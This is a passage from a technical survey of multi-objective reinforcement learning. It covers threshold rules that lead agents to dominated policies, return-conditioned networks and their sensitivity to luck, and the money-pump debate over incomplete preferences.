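| DD | (0.81, −12.61) | dominated by TI |
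| DT | (0.765, −5.5) | nondominated |
| TI | (0.85, −8.5) | nondominated |
| TD | (0.765, −6.715) | dominated by DT |
| TT | (0.7225, 0) | nondominated |

On the return leg, none of the three average rewards dominates another. On the outward leg, every route can lead to a nondominated policy: the indirect route to II, the direct route to DI or DT, and the teleporter to TI or TT. Stepwise choice therefore allows all nine policies. An agent that picks an action uniformly at random in each state gets each policy with probability 1/9, and a dominated one with probability 4/9. If it picks again on every trip, it averages about (0.84, −11.3), which TI dominates.

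ID and DI each face the 10% risk from pirates once, but on different legs. Compared with ID, DI saves 6.5 units of time on the way out and loses 2.1 on the way back. It saves one more unit because a tenth of its trips never reach the slow return leg.

### Using a threshold at each state

Suppose the user wants the shortest average time with a success probability above 0.88. Only II, ID and DI succeed often enough, and DI is the fastest of them. Fixed weights can't select DI, because II, TI or TT scores higher at every weighting.

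A user who applied the threshold to the table of policies would choose DI immediately. An agent that uses Q-learning instead applies the threshold in each state, to the returns it expects from the actions there. Vamplew and colleagues work out what such an agent does even if all its estimates are correct:

1. On the return leg, it rejects the teleporter, which succeeds with probability 0.85. The other two routes pass, and the agent chooses the direct one because it takes 7.9 units on average instead of 10.
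2. On the outward leg, the agent expects to return directly, so it compares ID, DD and TD. Only ID has a success probability above 0.88.
3. The agent settles on ID, which takes 5.4 units longer than DI and succeeds no more often.

### Why the right action depends on other branches

The mistake occurs on the return leg. The trader chooses a return route only if the outward leg succeeded, and compares that route's success probability with 0.88 as if the route were the whole trip. But the average also includes trips that failed on the way out. A trader who flew out directly therefore needs a return route that succeeds with probability above 0.88/0.9, or about 0.978. A trader who teleported out would need a probability above 0.88/0.85, which is more than 1, so no return route is good enough. A threshold of 0.88 on the return leg is right only for a trader who flew out indirectly. Keeping track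 of the reward so far doesn't help, because the success objective gives no reward until the trader gets home.

Daniel Bryce, William Cushing and Subbarao Kambhampati analysed this problem for planning algorithms in 2007, and Vamplew and colleagues pointed out that it also affects reinforcement learning. In the planners' example, an action that costs 1 leads to one of two branches:

- The first branch occurs with probability 0.2. The agent can spend 50 on a plan that always succeeds, or 10 on one that succeeds half the time.
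- The second branch occurs with probability 0.8. The agent can spend 30 on a plan that succeeds three-quarters of the time, or give up at no cost.

The agent wants the lowest average cost with an overall success probability of at least 0.6. If it requires 0.6 in each branch, it spends 50 in the first and 30 in the second, for an overall success probability of 0.8 at an average cost of 35. The best policy spends 10 in the first branch, which lowers the overall success probability to 0.7 and the average cost to 27. The first branch then falls short of 0.6, but the agent reaches it so rarely that the second branch keeps the overall probability above 0.6.

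If the two probabilities are reversed, the policy that was best succeeds only 55% of the time. The agent should instead spend 50 in the first branch and give up in the second, which succeeds 80% of the time at a cost of 41. The best choice changes in both branches, although the options in each stay the same. To choose correctly in one branch, the agent has to know how often each branch occurs and what it would do in the other.

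In the original version of this example, no policy dominates another, so the threshold rule leaves the user 8 units worse off but doesn't produce a dominated policy. The same mistake does produce a dominated policy in Space Traders.

### When the plan conflicts with the rule

If an agent's only preferences come from Pareto dominance, the one-way principle ensures that a nondominated policy never requires an action the agent disprefers. The threshold rule does not ensure this. DI requires an indirect return, but on the return leg the rule ranks the direct route higher. An agent could still carry out DI through resolute choice, but only by acting against its own rule. The dam operator who ranked policies by the lower of two averages faced the same conflict.

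Judging every trip separately would remove the conflict, but a single trip either succeeds or fails, so a threshold of 0.88 would then require every trip to succeed. Only II meets that requirement. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2021) argue in *The impact of environmental stochasticity on value-based multiobjective reinforcement learning* that a user who specifies a probability of success cares about the average over many trips.

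Applying a rule at each step can be right when the harm occurs at each step. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of workers who handle toxic substances. A large dose in one day can cause immediate harm, so a manager has reason to evaluate each day's dose separately. But the month's total and the long-run average also matter, and the paper notes that existing methods don't optimise for all these timescales at once. In Space Traders, the user cares about the whole trip and has no reason to limit the risk of any single leg.

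### A random mixture that beats DI

DI is nondominated only among deterministic policies. Vamplew and colleagues show that an agent that follows TI with probability 0.65 and II with probability 0.35 averages (0.9025, −13.225), which is better than DI on both objectives. Since both policies return indirectly, the agent only has to randomise the outward leg. If the user needs only the required 0.88, the agent can follow II on slightly over a fifth of trips and reduce the average time to about 11.2.

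But the mixture is less predictable. A successful trip always takes 16 units under DI, while under the mixture it takes either 10 or 22. Vamplew and colleagues (2021) compare this to a fishing company that depends on its average catch for cash flow, but has trouble storing very large catches and disappoints customers after small ones. Such a company might want the best average catch subject to a limit on variation, or the best deterministic policy.

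### What learning agents did

Vamplew and colleagues also trained agents on Space Traders, using the threshold rule and 20,000 trips per run. Of 20 runs, 12 ended with ID and one with DI, which they attribute to chance. Ding (2022) repeated the experiment in *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*, where 13 runs ended with ID, four with II, one with DI and two with IT, which doesn't meet the threshold.

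The results varied because the agents' estimates were noisy. After each trip, an agent moved its estimates about 1% of the way towards the latest result. When the true success probability is 0.9, an estimate updated this way is typically off by about 0.02, which is as large as the gap between 0.9 and the threshold. In one of the 2021 runs, the estimate for the direct return fell below 0.88 late in training. By then the agent rarely explored, so it didn't try that route often enough to correct the estimate, and it ended with II.

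Ding then gradually reduced the learning rate to zero, so that streaks of good or bad luck late in training had little effect. The more accurate estimates led the agent to end with ID, the dominated policy, in all 20 runs.

Thresholds also make small errors more harmful. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) explain in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* that a small error with a weighted sum can only make the agent switch to an action that is nearly as good, while the same error with a threshold can make it accept an action that falls short of the threshold, with an arbitrarily large loss.

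In *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) tested how adding the same amount to every value estimate affects which policy is chosen, using the returns of ten nondominated policies from a version of Deep Sea Treasure. With a weighted sum, the choice never changed, because every score rose equally. With a threshold, even very small additions caused many wrong choices, and large ones made almost every choice wrong.

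They also found that ties can lead the agent to a worse policy, though ties are harmless with fixed weights. In their example, the user's utility function scores (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1) at 9, and (8, −3, −3) at 7. The two policies that score 9 begin with the same action and differ only in the next. If the agent chooses between them at random, it learns that the first action leads on average to (7, −3, −3). That average scores only 5 and is dominated by (8, −3, −3), so the agent switches to (8, −3, −3) and misses both policies that score 9. Always choosing the lower-numbered action in a tie reduced the share of runs that ended this way by almost 30 percentage points. Some runs still did, partly because an agent's estimates can make it switch between actions while it is learning.

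### Attempts to find DI

Ding's thesis and a follow-up study, *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024), tested several ways to make the agent find DI. The table shows how many runs out of 20 ended with DI.

| Method | Constant learning rate | Learning rate reduced to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 1 | 0 |
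| Redesigned rewards | 10 | 20 |
| MOSS | 15 | 20 |
| Two-phase MOSS | 13 | 13 |
| Choosing among whole policies | 14 | 20 |

The redesigned rewards give −1 on the success objective when a trip fails, and the equivalent threshold is 0.76. After a direct outward flight, the agent's expected reward so far is −0.1. A direct return would add 0.8, for a total of 0.7, which is below the threshold. An indirect return would add 1, for a total of 0.9, so the agent chooses it.

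This solution depends on the layout of the task. When Ding and colleagues added a state to the direct outward route, the agent's expected reward so far was again zero when it chose how to return. None of the 20 runs with a constant learning rate found DI. In the 2025 version of the study, which used a decreasing rate, the agent again settled on ID.

MOSS, short for multi-objective stochastic state Q-learning, adds information about trips that never reach the current state. It scores each action a as

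U(a) = p · [ P + Q(a) ] + (1 − p) · E

where p is the probability of reaching the state, P is the average reward collected by then, Q(a) is the expected return from a onwards, and E is the average return of trips that miss the state. After a direct outward flight, p is 0.9, P is (0, −6) and E is (0, −1). An indirect return scores 0.9 × (1, −16) + 0.1 × (0, −1) = (0.9, −14.5), which is DI's expected vector return. A direct return has an overall success probability of 0.81, so the agent rejects it.

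MOSS found DI in all 20 runs with a decreasing learning rate, but a second test casts doubt on that success. Ding swapped the travel times of the two legs. ID then averaged (0.9, −15.5) and dominated DI, which averaged (0.9, −18.7). MOSS still chose DI in 15 runs with a constant learning rate and in all 20 with a decreasing one.

Ding and colleagues trace this error to exploration. The agent calculates p from all its trips, including those where it tries a risky outward route, so p stays below 1 even if its preferred route is safe. Once p falls below about 0.978, a direct return fails the threshold after any outward route, so the agent always returns indirectly, which happens to be right in the original task.

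Ding's two-phase version gathers these statistics only while the agent follows the policy it currently considers best. If that policy is wrong, the statistics describe the wrong policy, and the agent can get stuck following it. With the travel times swapped, only 6 of 20 runs found ID.

The last method lets the agent choose one of the nine policies at the start of each trip and follow it throughout. The agent no longer applies the threshold state by state, so only noise can lead it to the wrong policy. In one run with a constant learning rate, a series of lucky trips twice raised the estimated success probability of DD above the threshold, although its true value is 0.81. With a decreasing rate, all 20 runs found DI. The method scales poorly because the number of deterministic policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With three actions, there are 9 policies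 for two states and about 3.5 billion for 20 states.

Policy-search methods adjust the parameters of a whole policy directly, so they don't need to list the policies, but Vamplew and colleagues note that they tend to produce randomised policies. Ding and colleagues also report that K-learning, which Vincent proposed in 2024, usually finds the best deterministic policy in these tasks by making the agent's estimates depend on the entire path so far. However, the memory it needs grows exponentially with the number of states.

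## Conditioning the policy on a target return or on reward so far

An agent can choose actions based on its current state and a few numbers that summarise its path so far, whereas K-learning stores the whole path. These numbers can be the reward the agent has already received or the return it still has to obtain, which is the target vector.

The reward received so far and the return still needed are easy to confuse because, without discounting, they add up to the original target. An agent that started with a target of (5,0) and has received (2,0) still needs (3,0). But an agent that knows only that it has received (2,0) can't work out its original target.

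### Reward so far doesn't rank the remaining options

Suppose that in the two-step tree, moving on gives an immediate reward of (1,0), and the later rewards are one unit of power lower, so the totals stay the same. At the second state, the agent can add (1,1) to the reward it already has, for a total of A− = (2,1), or add (0,3), for a total of B = (1,3). Neither option dominates the other, whether we compare the added rewards or the totals.

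The same holds for any rewards. If the agent has received c, and x and y are two returns it could still obtain, then c + x dominates c + y exactly when x dominates y. Discounting doesn't change this, because it multiplies x and y by the same positive number. An agent that knows c and accepts any nondominated action can therefore still take A−.

The agent needs a record of its target or of what it turned down. If it moved on to obtain B, its target was (1,3). After it receives (1,0), the target becomes (0,3), which only B provides. Alternatively, it could remember that it turned down (3,1) and reject any action leading to a total dominated by (3,1). It would need the reward so far to calculate that total, but it couldn't infer from that reward that (3,1) had been available.

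Reward so far can still help an agent tell histories apart. In the seasonal example, the dam operator reaches summer with (2,0) after generating power in spring, or with (0,1) after irrigating, so a policy that conditions on reward so far can act differently in the two cases. Conditioning on it increases the number of policies the agent can carry out, but doesn't determine which one it should choose.

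### Maximising the utility of each episode's total

Conditioning on reward so far is essential when the user judges each episode separately, like the commuter fined for every late arrival, and the user's utility function u isn't a weighted sum. The agent then has to maximise E[u(total)], the average utility of the totals, rather than u(E[total]), the utility of the average total.

Suppose the dam operator's utility is power multiplied by irrigation. Spring weather provides (2,0) or (0,2) with equal probability, and in summer the operator can add either (2,0) or (0,2). An operator who knows what spring provided can choose the opposite one and finish with (2,2), for a utility of 4. An operator who doesn't know finishes with (2,2) half the time and otherwise with (4,0) or (0,4), which have a utility of 0, so the average utility is 2.

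Adding c to the state turns this into an ordinary problem with one objective. Without discounting, the equations are

V(s,c) = maxₐ E[ V(s′, c + r) ]

V(end, c) = u(c)

Here r is the reward vector for the current step, and the agent receives all its utility at the end. Choosing the best action for each combination of s and c maximises expected utility over the whole episode. However, the agent needs a separate value for every total reward it might have collected.

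A utility function u that increases with every objective keeps the agent from passing up A and then taking A−, as does any complete ranking that places A above A−. Conditioning on reward so far only lets the agent carry out the policy that u ranks highest.

The policy can still be dominated in expectation. With the same utility function, A and B are each worth 3 and the compromise (1.8, 1.8) is worth 3.24, so the agent prefers the compromise to a fair coin toss between A and B, even though the coin toss averages (2, 2), which dominates (1.8, 1.8). This preference is correct if the user judges each episode separately.

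If the user cares about averages, a record of reward so far is not enough, even if the record sums expected rewards instead of received ones. The original Space Traders agent that Ding and colleagues tested kept such a record and still usually ended with policy ID, which is dominated.

### How a Pareto Conditioned Network works

A Pareto Conditioned Network takes the target return as an extra input. Reymond and colleagues train the network on the agent's own past episodes. Each step becomes a training example that pairs the action the agent took with the state, the number of steps left and the return that followed.

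For example, an episode in the two-step tree that ends with B gives two examples. In the first state, with two steps left and a return of (1,3) to come, the action was to move on. In the second state, with one step left and (1,3) to come, the action was to take B. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. The agent acts at random for a few episodes and stores them.
2. The network learns to predict the action from the state, the steps left and the return. It gives each possible action a confidence score.
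3. The agent picks a nondominated return at random from its stored episodes and raises one objective by a random amount, up to one standard deviation of that objective among the nondominated returns. The result is its new target.
4. The agent runs an episode, choosing actions with higher confidence scores more often. After each step, it subtracts the reward it received from the target and reduces the number of steps left by one.
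5. It stores the new episode and trains the network again. When storage is full, it discards episodes whose returns are far from the nondominated ones or too similar to others.

After training, the user chooses a target and a number of steps, and the agent always takes the action with the highest confidence score.

If transitions are deterministic and the network is accurate, an agent with a target of (1,3) moves on and takes B. Like Pareto Q-learning, it avoids A− because the target records what it is trying to obtain. However, the network doesn't check for dominance, so if the stored episodes include A− and the user asks for (2,1), the agent can obtain that return.

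In 2022, Reymond and colleagues compared the network with two older methods that also don't assume a weighted sum. One is an evolution strategy that learns a distribution over policies, and the other is the radial algorithm, which trains a fixed number of separate policies. The tasks were Deep Sea Treasure, Minecart and Crossroad (a traffic-light control task). The table gives averages over five runs. The gap is the largest amount by which any vector on the front exceeds the nearest vector the method found, so lower is better.

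| Task | Measure | Pareto Conditioned Network | Evolution strategy | Radial algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | Hypervolume | 22,845 | 17,385 | 22,437 |
| Deep Sea Treasure | Gap | 0.039 | 0.687 | 0.667 |
| Minecart | Hypervolume | 197.6 | 123.8 | 123.9 |
| Minecart | Gap | 0.271 | 1.596 | 1.000 |
| Crossroad | Hypervolume | 539.5 | 429.1 | 466.0 |
| Crossroad | Gap | 0.247 | 0.660 | 0.408 |

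In further grid tasks with two to nine objectives, the evolution strategy matched or beat the network on the largest gap when there were up to four objectives, and the network did better when there were more.

These results show that one network can learn many good policies, including some that no weighted sum of the objectives selects. But hypervolume doesn't measure how reliably the network reaches a chosen target, because dominated returns don't lower its value.

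### When luck changes the target

Subtracting received rewards from the target can lower an agent's average return when those rewards depend on chance, as an earlier example showed. It can also make a dominated option look like the best match. Suppose the first action gives (2,0) or nothing, with equal probability, and the agent can then choose A, A− or B. The user wants the average first reward, (1,0), followed by A, so the target is (4,1).

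After a lucky start, the remaining target is (2,1), which A− matches exactly. After an unlucky start, the target is still (4,1), which is unattainable, and A is the closest option. An agent that takes the closest match therefore averages (3.5, 1), while always taking A would average (4,1). On lucky runs, the agent takes A− even though A is available, which it would never do if it chose a nondominated action at every step.

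Luck also affects which targets seem possible. The best stored episodes have a lucky start, followed by A for a return of (5,1) or B for a return of (3,3), but no policy averages either return. If the user asks for (5,1), A is the closest match after either start, so the agent averages (4,1). Asking for (4,1) does not produce that average.

Chen and Zilka (*Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL*, 2025) trained a Pareto Conditioned Network on a stochastic epidemic simulation to limit infections, deaths and economic disruption over 50 days. To estimate each front, they ran 20 episodes and kept the nondominated results. Each point on these fronts is the outcome of a single episode, so a lucky episode can appear there even if the policy that produced it does worse on average.

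The network can also learn the wrong actions from lucky episodes. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrates this with one objective and three actions that appear equally often in the training data. The first action always returns 1. The second returns 1 half the time, but large losses the other half bring its average down to −2.5. The third has a random return that is never exactly 1. Of the episodes that returned 1, two-thirds used the first action and one-third used the second. An agent that imitates these episodes in the same proportions averages −0.17, and more data of the same kind doesn't help.

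A trained Pareto Conditioned Network would select the safe action here, because it always takes the action with the highest confidence score. But if the training data contained that gamble more than twice as often as the safe action, most of the episodes with a return of 1 would be gambles that succeeded, and the network would select the gamble.

Paster and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way, even with unlimited data, can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that an episode reached it gives no information about how the chance events turned out. A payment of 1 does not meet this condition, because it implies that any gamble taken was won. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) similarly concludes that the method needs nearly deterministic transitions, a suitable target, and training data that includes the target return.

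With several objectives, a goal can pass the test and still belong to a dominated policy. In the earlier example with left and right states, the agent can get a return of (4,4) in either state. If the training data contains each action equally often, the state can't be inferred from a return of (4,4). The agent can therefore obtain (4,4) reliably, but the policy that does so is dominated in expectation by the one that averages (5,5). No single episode returns (5,5), so that return never appears in the network's training examples.

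### Corrections for luck

Paster and colleagues propose a correction called ESPER. It groups episodes so that an episode's group doesn't help predict how chance events turn out, then replaces each episode's return with its group's average. In the gambling example, each group could contain all the episodes that took the same action. The safe action would then have a return of 1, and the gamble that sometimes pays 1 would have a return of −2.5.

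They tested ESPER on this example and on two games with random elements. The table shows each method's best average score over three runs, with 1 as the highest possible score. Conservative Q-learning is an established method that estimates the value of each action from recorded data.

| Task | Conditioning on returns | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
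| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

*Dichotomy of Control* (2022) objects that the groups can still contain information about luck, which the agent can't reproduce, and proposes another way to separate what the agent controls from what it doesn't.

Group averages could in principle also help with several objectives. A group with equal numbers of (10,0) episodes from the left and (0,10) episodes from the right would average (5,5), so the network could learn what to do in each state to obtain that average. But Paster and colleagues tested only one objective, and their results don't show how much luck worsens the performance of a Pareto Conditioned Network.

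*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) traces these failures to a mismatch between the training goal and the measure used to evaluate the agent. The gambling example fits this explanation. Choosing all three actions equally often gives a return of exactly 1 in half of all episodes, and imitating those successful episodes raises this to five-sixths, but a user who cares about average return is still worse off.

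### Newer conditioned agents

*Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2024) adapts the Pareto Conditioned Network for cases where each objective is the benefit to a different group of people. The new version, the Lorenz Conditioned Network, keeps the same inputs but gives priority to episodes that share benefits more equally. To compare two vectors, it sorts each from lowest to highest, replaces the entries with running totals and checks whether one result dominates the other. For example, (8,0) becomes (0,8) and (5,3) becomes (3,8), so (5,3) is better.

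This comparison ranks some pairs that Pareto dominance leaves unranked. B becomes (1,4) and A− becomes (1,3), so an agent using this rule would choose B at the second state. But the rule still leaves some pairs unranked, such as (2.8, 1) and (1.8, 1.8). If those were the options at the second state, the agent could again finish with something worse than A.

Michailidis and colleagues tested the network on planning transport lines in Xi'an and Amsterdam, with two to ten groups and deterministic transitions. In Xi'an, the Lorenz network had a higher hypervolume than the original network with more than four groups. With ten groups, the original network produced over 60 nondominated policies and the Lorenz network fewer than ten. Their theorem describes how the set of acceptable vectors shrinks as the user demands more equality, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained network obtains any of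 those vectors.

Other agents take preference weights as an input. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained one on recorded episodes from simulated robots. The network also has an input for the return still to come, but when the agent acts, this input stays at the highest normalised value for every objective, so only the weights specify the trade-off. In 36 comparisons with MODULI, an earlier method, the median improvement was 0.98% in hypervolume and 29.44% in how evenly the policies covered the front. The network imitates recorded episodes instead of maximising a weighted sum, so the proof that fixed weights avoid dominated policies doesn't apply, even though the weights stay constant. Yang and colleagues use the best episodes in the data for part of the training, but note that even these may not be Pareto-optimal.

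Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, do prove that each preference selects a nondominated return, though only under certain conditions. They replace the weighted sum with a function of the average return vector f:

u(f, ω) = −τ log Σₖ exp( ωₖ(Iₖ − fₖ)/τ )

Here I is a vector at least as high as any attainable return on every objective, ωₖ is the weight on objective k, and τ controls how smooth the function is. When τ is small, the function mainly penalises the largest weighted shortfall from I.

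Kubo and colleagues prove that each set of strictly positive weights selects exactly one return vector, that this vector is Pareto-optimal, and that each Pareto-optimal vector has a set of weights that selects it. For example, if the attainable returns are the mixtures of A and B, then equal weights and I = (3,3) select (2,2). A weighted sum with equal weights would give all the mixtures the same score.

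Kubo and colleagues also give an algorithm that approaches the selected return. It repeatedly improves a complete policy, using the same weights in every state during each update, so it doesn't apply the nonlinear function separately at each state. The proof holds for problems with finitely many states and actions, provided the user accepts randomised policies. It doesn't cover the neural network version, which they tested only in experiments. On eight tasks with discrete actions, that version had an average hypervolume rank of 1.75 among six methods, and the next best had 3.00.

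### Checking whether the agent follows its input

High scores don't prove that a conditioned agent follows the user's choice. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent that takes preference weights as input with two that ignore them. In two of three games, an agent that ignored preferences had the highest hypervolume. In Snake, for example, it scored 1.168, while the conditioned agent scored 1.021.

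Another common measure, expected utility, also misses this problem. For each set of weights, it scores the best return the agent produced under any weights, even if the agent produced a worse return when given those particular weights.

De las Heras Molins and colleagues suggest using a rank correlation, from −1 to 1, to measure whether an objective's return rises with its weight. In Tetris, the correlations for the three objectives were between 0.695 and 0.874, so the agent largely responded as intended. In Snake, one objective's correlation was 0.959, but another's was −0.655, so giving that objective more weight tended to lower its return.

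A high correlation doesn't prove that the returns are nondominated, because they could all rise with their weights and still be below the front. For an agent with a target vector, a more direct test is to run it many times with the same target and compare its average return with that target, as Van Moffaert and Nowé did in the Pyramid.

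## The money-pump argument against incomplete preferences

The methods in the preceding sections change how an agent acts but leave its preferences incomplete. Some decision theorists argue instead that an agent that could knowingly trade its way from A to A− has irrational preferences and ought to have a complete ranking. A complete ranking prevents such trades, but the argument needs further premises to show that every agent without one is irrational, and philosophers dispute several of those premises.

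### Trading down and failing to trade up

Suppose an agent holds A, which is worth (3,1). A trader offers to swap it for B, worth (1,3). If the agent accepts, the trader then offers to swap B for A−, worth (2,1). The agent has a preferential gap at each swap, so it may accept both and end with A−. This is the two-step tree again. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson calls it the Single-Souring Money Pump because a soured version of A appears at the end.

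In the single-sweetening version, the agent starts with A−. The trader again offers B, and if the agent accepts, the trader then offers A in exchange for B. If the agent refuses B, the trader never offers A, and the agent keeps A−, although two swaps would have given it A.

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, has suggested that an agent with incomplete preferences should swap only for something it strictly prefers to what it holds. This rule protects the agent in the single-souring pump, because it doesn't prefer B to A and so refuses the first swap. In the single-sweetening pump, it refuses B for the same reason and ends up with a dominated result. An agent that instead accepts every swap except for something it prefers less than what it holds avoids a dominated result in the single-sweetening pump but ends up with one in the single-souring pump.

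| Rule | Single-souring pump (starts with A) | Single-sweetening pump (starts with A−) |
|---|---|---|
| Swap only for something preferred | keeps A | keeps A−, dominated by A |
| Swap unless the offer is less preferred | ends with A−, dominated by A | ends with A |
| Stepwise choice, counting later offers | may end with A−, dominated by A | ends with A or B |

Under either swapping rule, an agent considers only the current offer. Under stepwise choice, it also looks ahead, so it won't keep A− while it can still get A. It can end up with a worse option only when it has already passed up the better one.

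Refusing B is a clear mistake only if the agent knows that an offer of A will follow. Suppose the offer comes with probability q. An agent that accepts B and then takes A if it is offered averages (1 + 2q, 3 − 2q). This average dominates A− if q is at least 1/2. If q is smaller, the average has less power than A−, and neither dominates the other.

### The premises

A simple version of the argument has four premises:

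1. Incomplete preferences permit each step. The agent has a gap between the two options at each choice, so it may take either.
2. A rational agent can't end up with something worse, by its own preferences, than it could have had.
3. The agent knows the whole tree in advance.
4. If some possible situation would lead an agent with certain preferences to act irrationally, those preferences are irrational everywhere.

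From these it follows that incomplete preferences are irrational, even for an agent that never meets such a trader.

The first premise depends on Gustafsson's Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach. When the agent chooses between B and A−, it can no longer get A, so A is irrelevant. The third premise rules out the excuse that the agent only lacked information, which might explain a loss to a better-informed trader. The fourth reflects the idea that an agent's rationality shouldn't depend on luck in who it trades with.

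Gustafsson uses narrower versions of two of these premises. The second forbids only knowingly paying for what one could have kept for free. This covers the single-souring pump but not the single-sweetening one, where an agent that refuses B ends with what it started with. A designer who wants a nondominated policy would still count that as a failure. The fourth applies only to preferences that *force* an agent to act irrationally, and the pumps described so far don't force the agent to do so.

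### Forcing and nonforcing pumps

A money pump is forcing if the agent's preferences require each step, and nonforcing if they only permit it. Cyclic preferences lead to forcing pumps. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, and also prefers X−, a slightly worse version of X, to Y. The agent holds X, and a trader will offer to swap it for X−, then Y, then Z, stopping as soon as the agent accepts.

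The agent reasons backwards from the last offer, where it would take Z because it prefers Z to X. At the offer before that, it is in effect choosing between Y and Z, so it would take Y. The first offer is then a choice between X− and Y, and it takes X−. It has paid for X, which it could have kept by refusing every offer, and any other choice at any point would have gone against a strict preference.

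Neither the single-souring nor the single-sweetening pump works this way. An agent holding A can refuse B, or accept B and then refuse A−, without acting against any preference. An agent holding A− can likewise accept B. The trader can't count on a profit either, because the agent may stop at B. In that case, the trader has only exchanged B for A.

### Why Gustafsson thinks permission leads to force

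Gustafsson agrees that nonforcing pumps are poor schemes for exploiting anyone, but argues that it is still a problem if the agent is permitted to go along with one. Accepting both swaps in the single-souring pump is irrational, because the agent ends up with A− when it could have kept A. An agent can only act one moment at a time, so if a series of choices is irrational while the agent's beliefs and preferences are in order, at least one choice in the series must be irrational. By separability, swapping B for A− is not irrational, so swapping A for B must be.

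Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational now can't depend on what the agent will do later. So swapping A for B is irrational even for an agent that then keeps B. The resulting precautionary rule is that an agent shouldn't pass up an option if doing so might leave it with a soured version of that option and can't lead to anything it prefers to the option.

A cautious agent never loses in the single-souring pump, but it can never obtain B there. Precaution doesn't protect the agent when both branches contain a soured option. Let B− be (1,2), a soured version of B. If one branch offers A− or B and the other offers A or B−, the agent may end up with a dominated result whichever branch it enters. Gustafsson doesn't base the argument on this tree, because the trader might again only exchange B for A.

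The tree that does carry the argument is the Precaution Money Pump. It needs one more option, A−− = (1.5, 1), which is a soured version of A− but still incomparable with B. The agent starts with A and receives up to four offers:

| Offer | Accept and stop | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− = (2,1) | go to offer 2 |
| 2 | A−− = (1.5,1) | go to offer 3 |
| 3 | B = (1,3) | go to offer 4 |
| 4 | B− = (1,2) | keep A = (3,1) |

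A cautious agent again reasons from the end:

- At offer 4 it has a gap between B− and A, so it might choose either.
- At offer 3, refusing might leave it with B−, which is worse than B, and can't bring it anything it prefers to B. Precaution requires it to accept B.
- At offer 2 it expects to get B if it refuses. It has a gap between A−− and B, so it might choose either.
- At offer 1, refusing might leave it with A−−, which is worse than A−, and can't bring it anything it prefers to A−. Precaution requires it to accept A−.

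The agent accepts the first offer and ends with (2,1), although it could have kept (3,1) by refusing every offer. Given the rule of precaution, this pump is forcing.

One could object that an agent has no reason to be cautious if it knows it will refuse every offer. Gustafsson considers an agent that is certain how it will break ties, and answers that the rule can be derived without assuming anything about what the agent expects. The derivation would fail if the agent's way of breaking ties made it irrational to choose otherwise later, but that would contradict separability.

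The case for completeness depends heavily on separability. *Decision Theory for Agents with Incomplete Preferences* (2013) mentions that agents might escape the pumps by violating separability, either by committing to plans or by taking their past decisions into account. Gustafsson compares the lost option A to a sunk cost, which a rational agent ignores. But attending to sunk costs is normally a mistake because it leads people to choose something they like less. An agent that keeps B because it once gave up A isn't choosing something it likes less, since it doesn't prefer A− to B.

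### Are there coherence theorems?

Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires. Writers on AI safety have often made the related prediction that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility. They argue that "coherence theorems" show that any other agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies. In 2023, Thornley replied that no such theorems exist.

Thornley reviews the theorems usually cited to show that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems don't refer to dominated strategies. Dutch book theorems show that some agents will accept bets that lose for certain, but they constrain the agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem links undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences over outcomes are complete.

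Money-pump arguments depend on premises such as separability, so they are not theorems. Thornley proposes that an agent refuse anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. In the Precaution Money Pump, an agent that follows this rule would refuse B− at the last offer because it had already turned down B. It can therefore safely refuse every offer and keep A.

Some critics reply that Thornley has replaced one assumption with several. They say the agent now needs a memory, a special rule and advance knowledge of the offers, and that agents usually lack that knowledge outside small decision trees. The critics are right about memory, since an agent with a complete and transitive ranking avoids the single-souring pump without remembering anything. But such an agent needs foresight too. With a fixed weight of 0.8 on power, A− scores 1.8 and B scores 1.4, so an agent that considers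 only the current offer refuses B and never gets A, which scores 2.6.

Others have asked for an example of an agent that doesn't maximise utility and yet avoids dominated results. One candidate sometimes picks A and sometimes B when choosing between them, does the same with A− and B, and always picks A over A−. If it were maximising a utility function, A and B would have equal utility, and so would A− and B. A and A− would then have equal utility too, which contradicts its preference for A. If this agent remembers what it has turned down, it never trades from A to A−.

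The complete class theorem suggests a more serious objection, because a similar result holds for vector returns. Qiu and colleagues showed that if policies may randomise and the user judges them by their average returns, every nondominated policy maximises some weighted sum of the return's components, with fixed positive weights. An agent whose choices fit no single set of such weights must then be following a dominated policy.

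Suppose the next season is wet or dry with equal probability. In a wet season the dam operator can choose A or B, and in a dry one A− or B.

| Policy | Wet | Dry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | B | A− | (1.5, 2) |
| Alternative | A | B | (2, 2) |

The operator who follows the original policy never acts against a preference and never takes anything worse than an option it turned down earlier. Thornley's rule therefore doesn't help, even though the alternative has a higher average. This result covers one decision problem at a time, so the weights may differ between problems, and it assumes that the agent ought to care about averages, so it isn't quite the kind of coherence theorem that Thornley denies. Whether incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies therefore depends partly on what counts as dominated when outcomes are uncertain.

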